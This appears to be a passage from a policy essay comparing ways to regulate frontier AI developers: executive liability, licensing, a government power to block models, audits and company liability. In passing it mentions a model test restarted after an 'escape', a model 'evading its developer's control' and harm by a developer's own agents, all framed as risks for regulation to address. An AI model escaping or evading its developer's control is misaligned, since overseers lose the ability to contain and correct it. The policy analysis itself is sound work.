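Lawmakers can reduce that temptation by rewarding disclosure. In US aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could be much more lenient about incidents that developers report within days than about those that investigators discover. It could also punish destroying or falsifying records more severely than the original mistake.

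Some critics also expect good people to refuse jobs that could send them to prison. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes British interviews in which people in the industry said the regime had had little effect on recruitment. Their accounts did not support reports that candidates wanted "danger money" to take senior roles. Slow approvals were a bigger nuisance, especially for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries.

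Interviews with people in the industry may miss those who left it or never applied. The absence of extra pay for the risk of punishment may mean that managers are confident of doing the job properly, or that they think punishment is too unlikely to worry about. The enforcement figures make the second explanation plausible. A law that regularly jailed AI executives could frighten off more candidates than the British regime has, and frontier developers already compete for the few people who understand the technology.

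### Disasters that have not happened yet

Executives learn from experience, which misleads them about rare disasters. If skipping a test creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a company that skips it once a year for ten years has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe the whole time. The managers who took the risk will then look faster and more successful than those who didn't, and boards may well promote them.

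Legislators have tried to solve this in mining by making safety violations punishable whether or not they kill anyone. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had pushed for production while federal inspectors repeatedly cited the mine for safety violations. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety standards, a charge that did not require prosecutors to prove he caused the explosion. He received a year in prison, the maximum for that offence.

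However, prosecutors brought the charge only after 29 people had died. They could have brought it earlier, when it might have saved lives, but a mine with many citations and no explosion attracts little attention. An offence that doesn't require harm is much more useful if a regulator enforces it routinely.

A harder objection is that some AI executives already accept far worse risks than prison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly". The prospect of a trial may not do much to deter someone who keeps building a technology despite that estimate, particularly if the worst outcome would also destroy the courts.

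This is a good argument against relying on punishment after a catastrophe. It is much weaker against penalties for smaller failures, because an executive can believe that building AI is worth the danger and still not want to lose the company next month over a missing test report. Many executives also say they take risks because a rival would otherwise get there first. A duty that bound all American developers equally would weaken that excuse, though it would not bind Chinese ones. To stop an executive who doesn't care about punishment, the government would need the power to block the release.

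### When personal liability seems to work

Executives need to know what they must do. The PRA could point to specific checks that Abarca had failed to make. A rule for AI developers could be just as specific, such as "Do not restart a test after an escape until someone has found the cause." An executive could follow that rule without hiring a lawyer to interpret it.

The penalty should also apply long before any serious harm occurs. A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Frequent, modest penalties for skipped tests or late incident reports would therefore probably achieve more than a 20-year sentence that prosecutors never seek. Prison would still be appropriate for executives who lie to investigators or knowingly endanger people.

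For personal liability to work, someone has to detect violations. In 2016 the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled dozens of studies of corporate crime. They found little evidence that punishment alone deters companies, and better results where regulators combined methods such as inspections, advice and penalties. The United States has no regulator that could do this for frontier AI.

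Even a good regulator depends on people inside the company. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17 per cent of them, while the SEC exposed 7 per cent. Employees are even more important at an AI developer, because outsiders usually can't see its internal tests. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers who report serious dangers. Those protections should cover everyone with access to the tests, including contractors, and an executive who tries to identify an anonymous whistleblower should be punished as Staley was, but with a larger fine.

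## How do these measures compare with licensing, audits and company liability?

Neither export controls nor executive liability puts an inspector inside an AI company, so a skipped safety test may never be discovered. Licensing and audits would give outsiders a right to inspect. A lawsuit against the company usually comes after someone has been harmed, but it lets the victim's lawyers demand internal documents.

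### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until an agency approves it, much as a drug company needs approval for a new medicine. A release licence would cover American users too, whereas an export licence depends on who receives the model.

Officially, the United States has no licensing system for frontier AI models. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to show their most capable models to the government before release, and stated that it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it.

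*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Much of its evidence concerns OpenAI's decision on 26 June to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, although no law had required OpenAI to wait for permission.

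The administration can answer that a request is not a licence requirement, and the order supports this. The White House also told Congress earlier in the year to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. But neither point explains why OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted.

The threat of an export order probably makes developers more willing to wait when the government asks. If a developer refuses, BIS can send it a letter the same afternoon without publishing a rule or asking a judge. A developer that cannot separate foreign users from Americans then has to shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. A twelve-day wait is less damaging than a shutdown, even for a company that expects to win in court eventually. The threat should weaken as developers learn to check nationality, because they could then keep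 their American customers.

One delayed launch is weak evidence of a whole system. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the broader claim that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria, but it lists no examples.

A licensing law could give developers published criteria, a deadline and an appeal, none of which they have now. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which could let officials, for example, give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other's.

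Licensing also has drawbacks. An agency would have to pay for expert staff who can judge a model quickly. A House discussion draft would give CAISI, the government's testing body, $100 million a year, though some of that would fund other work. A developer of open-weight models could argue that a release licence is a prior restraint on speech, as Daniel Bernstein did about encryption licences. A licence requirement that applied only to public releases would not have covered the prototype that caused most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

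### A power to block a dangerous model

Anthropic proposes a narrower power, under which developers could release models unless the government stopped them. Dario Amodei argued for regulation in a June essay, *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026), published with Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would let governments block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

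Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if a disaster causing over $1 billion in damage, or at least 51 deaths or serious injuries, was both foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early, private draft.

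Many critics think the thresholds are too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the thresholds exclude AI-powered fraud entirely. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet them.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company took the thresholds from California law. But California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for, not to decide when a government may stop a model. A threshold that suits planning can be far too high for emergency action. The word "imminent" could be an even bigger problem, because a judge might not apply it to a 1 per cent chance of a $2 trillion disaster, although the expected loss is $20 billion.

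The draft's procedure is also demanding. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. That seems a smaller problem than he suggests, since Commerce would already have had to show an imminent catastrophe. His stronger objection is that the draft appears to bar states and their courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, which would leave fewer ways to halt one than there are now.

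Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would let officials write detailed rules and give them a stronger emergency power. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock adds that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken both powers for fear that a president would abuse them.

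David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, complained that the rules could reach much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. If the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending conditions, the rules would cover few start-ups.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome. Commerce forced Anthropic's best models offline in June, and the draft would make officials prove their case before blocking a model. The company spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). This interest is a reason to compare the draft with proposals from people who do not sell models, but it does not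 make the proposal wrong. A company without Anthropic's history might also want a judge involved.

After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and other reports. Cimino also said that the new power would not replace export controls. That creates a large loophole, because BIS is part of Commerce and the ban on other agencies would not obviously stop it from sending another letter. Officials in a hurry would probably send a letter, which no judge has to approve, rather than try to persuade a judge.

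Under ARI's blueprint, a senior official's emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this had been the only power available in June, the order that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June would have expired at the same time on 15 June unless the government had gone to court. Fable 5 actually returned on 1 July, and no judge examined the evidence. ARI's approach seems better suited to an emergency than Anthropic's, because the model is offline during the legal dispute but the company doesn't have to wait long for a hearing.

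### Disclosure and audits

California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. The three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

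California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws, like Illinois's SB 315, penalise the company rather than its executives.

The European Union's AI Act also fines companies, but its fines can be much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

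A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns California's maximum fine for one violation in about ten and a half minutes, and Europe's maximum of $1.5 billion in eleven days. In the earlier example of a company that skips its final tests, releasing early was worth $3 billion even after allowing for the risk of disaster. The European fine would halve that gain, while the Californian fine would barely reduce it.

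Another weakness of disclosure is that developers write their own safety frameworks. Under ARI's proposal, the government would set minimum standards and examine whether each developer meets them, including for models used only internally. The rules would apply to companies that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

Anthropic's draft relies on outside evaluators. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic's June framework proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent this, according to The Decoder. ARI would send fees through a fund run by the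 regulator, limit the share of an evaluator's income that could come from one developer, and make evaluators rotate.

An audit could have helped in July. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's incident records might have connected the message board in May with the alert on 27 June, a connection the company's own responders did not make. But the evaluator would have needed continuous access, since an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over six weeks. Someone would also have needed the authority to stop the tests.

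### Making the company pay

If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Lawmakers don't have to decide in advance which precautions those are, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. Company liability also compensates victims, unlike an export ban or a prison sentence, and claimants don't have to prove what one executive knew.

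A lawsuit can sometimes prevent harm as well. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. If a court agreed, the order would cover internal tests, which a licence for public releases would not.

Company liability deters only up to the value of the company's assets. It also works poorly against harms that victims cannot trace. A hospital may never learn which model helped an attacker write the code that shut it down. If the attacker used stolen weights, the hospital would have to show that the developer's poor security made the attack possible.

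SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, would limit AI developers' liability for the worst disasters, such as mass deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to AI Directory, a developer would generally not be liable when someone used its model to cause such harm if it had written its own safety plan and posted it online. Anthropic opposes the bill.

The bill's limit on liability is oddly placed, because a developer could owe damages for a disaster that cost $900 million and nothing for one that cost $2 billion. A supporter could argue that one criminal should not be able to bankrupt a careful developer. Congress also limited liability for nuclear accidents, but in return it required plant operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared compensation fund after a large accident. Posting a safety plan provides no such compensation for victims.

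Most of the federal proposals would keep company liability. McGuireWoods, a law firm, found that the House discussion draft would leave ordinary state-law claims largely intact. Cimino says Anthropic's draft does the same.

### The options side by side

Governments have tried few of these measures on AI, so the ratings below are judgements about how each would probably work. The ratings for executive liability assume a new law that assigns duties to named managers, because existing law rarely makes them liable. The ratings for the power to block assume the version in Anthropic's draft.

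| Measure | Theft of weights | Use by hostile states | Misuse by customers | Harm by a developer's own agents | Reckless decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Weak: thieves do not apply for licences | Moderate: they can delay access by months | Weak: American criminals keep access | None: an internal test exports nothing | Weak: a domestic release breaks no export rule |
| Executive liability | Moderate: one manager answers for security | Weak: spies can deceive a careful manager | Moderate: a manager answers for the safeguards | Strong: a manager answers for containment | Strong: it can punish a skipped test |
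| Licensing before release | Moderate: the agency can demand good security first | Moderate: the agency can demand checks on customers | Moderate: the agency can test safeguards, but users will bypass some | Weak: the agents may never reach the public | Moderate: a company cannot skip tests the agency requires |
| Power to block | Weak: an order cannot recover a stolen copy | Weak: most spying falls below the threshold | Weak: so does most crime, and fraud is excluded | Moderate: a judge can stop internal use, but only in extreme cases | Weak: most bad decisions create no imminent catastrophe |
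| Disclosure and audits | Moderate: evaluators can test security | Weak: evaluators do not monitor customers | Moderate: evaluators can find weak safeguards | Moderate: evaluators can spot warnings but not stop a test | Moderate: they can expose a skipped test |
| Company liability | Weak: victims must trace the harm to the theft | Weak: a state's attack is hard to trace to a developer's mistake | Moderate: victims can sue over poor safeguards | Strong: the company ran the agents, if it can afford the damages | Weak: the gain may exceed what the company can lose |

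The next table applies the four tests of effectiveness.

| Measure | Does it reach the harm? | Can anyone enforce it? | Does it change behaviour beforehand? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only if a foreigner gets the model or its answers | Yes for closed models, no for published weights | Yes, within hours | Allies, customers and foreign staff lose access |
| Executive liability | Only where a law gives the manager a duty | With difficulty, unless a regulator can demand records | Yes, if it punishes missed precautions | Less candour, and possibly fewer good managers |
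| Licensing before release | Yes for public models, no for internal ones | Yes, if the agency has enough experts | Yes, because the model waits for approval | Delay, and a chance for officials to play favourites |
| Power to block | Only for three kinds of catastrophe | Yes, if Commerce can get evidence | Only if a judge acts in time | Little for developers, but lesser dangers continue |
| Disclosure and audits | Yes, for whatever the evaluator examines | Easily for a missing report, less so for a poor one | Partly, because a warning may go unheeded | Fees and staff time |
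| Company liability | Yes, if a victim can identify the developer | Yes, but lawsuits take years | Yes, up to the value of the company's assets | Legal fees, insurance and some abandoned products |

### Could one executive answer for an export licence?

A named executive could be made responsible for the security of model weights under an export licence. BIS can already attach conditions to a licence, and breaking a condition violates the export rules. BIS could also require the company to name a senior manager who certifies every three months that it has met those conditions. ITAR's empowered official is a partial precedent, although that person signs applications and does not run the company's security.

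Suppose a developer wants to store its weights in a Japanese data centre, and BIS grants the licence on condition that two people approve every copy and the company logs each access. If the company complies but a thief gets in through an unknown flaw, the manager responsible for compliance has met their obligations. If the manager certified compliance when the log had been off for two months, prosecutors could build a case on the false statement to an export agency, without having to prove who stole the weights.

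A general security law could impose the same duty on the same manager whether or not an export takes place. Developers have already done some of the preparation. Anthropic, for example, describes how it protects its model weights in the framework it published under SB 53. ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its framework, but does not propose personal penalties for that officer.

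Audits would make personal liability easier to prove. John Park's conviction rested partly on a letter from inspectors that gave him reason to doubt his staff. An evaluator's report could give an AI executive similar reason for doubt, and the executive could not easily claim ignorance after receiving it.

### Does a licence protect a company from lawsuits?

Licensing and company liability can also conflict. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that the FDA's approval of a high-risk medical device blocked most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. Cimino cites the rules on such devices as a precedent for overriding some state AI laws. If an AI licensing law had the same effect, a mistake by the licensing agency could leave victims with nobody to sue.

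ARI would have the law state that passing an examination gives a developer no immunity. That seems right while evaluators are still learning how to test frontier models. A court could still treat a good examination as evidence that the company had been careful.

### Would executives hide what the agency needs to know?

Personal liability could deprive a licensing agency of information, because the developer usually learns about a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard first, and its executives might hide it to avoid a penalty. Suppose an executive who reports an incident faces a $1 million penalty, and investigators discover one hidden incident in five. The penalty for concealment must then exceed $5 million to make hiding an incident more expensive, on average, than reporting it. If the penalty after a report is $100,000, a concealment penalty of just over $500,000 is enough.

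The threat of prison could also make it harder for an agency to find out quickly what happened, because the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to answer questions if their answers could be used to prosecute them. Companies have no such right and must hand over their records, but records may not explain why someone restarted a test. If only one person knows the reason, that person may hire a lawyer and refuse to answer, even when the agency needs the explanation within hours.

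Congress could reduce this risk by separating the two jobs. With the attorney general's approval, federal agencies can already compel a witness to testify by promising that prosecutors will not use the testimony against that witness. An AI law could provide a faster version of this process for the first days after an incident. Prosecutors could still use evidence they found independently, but proving this can be difficult, so some guilty executives might avoid conviction.

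ARI's blueprint would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect companies that correct their own reporting errors in good faith. Knowingly false statements would still bring penalties. Lawmakers would need to extend the same protection to the executive who signs the report. Otherwise the executive, who decides what to tell the agency, would lack the company's incentive to disclose everything.
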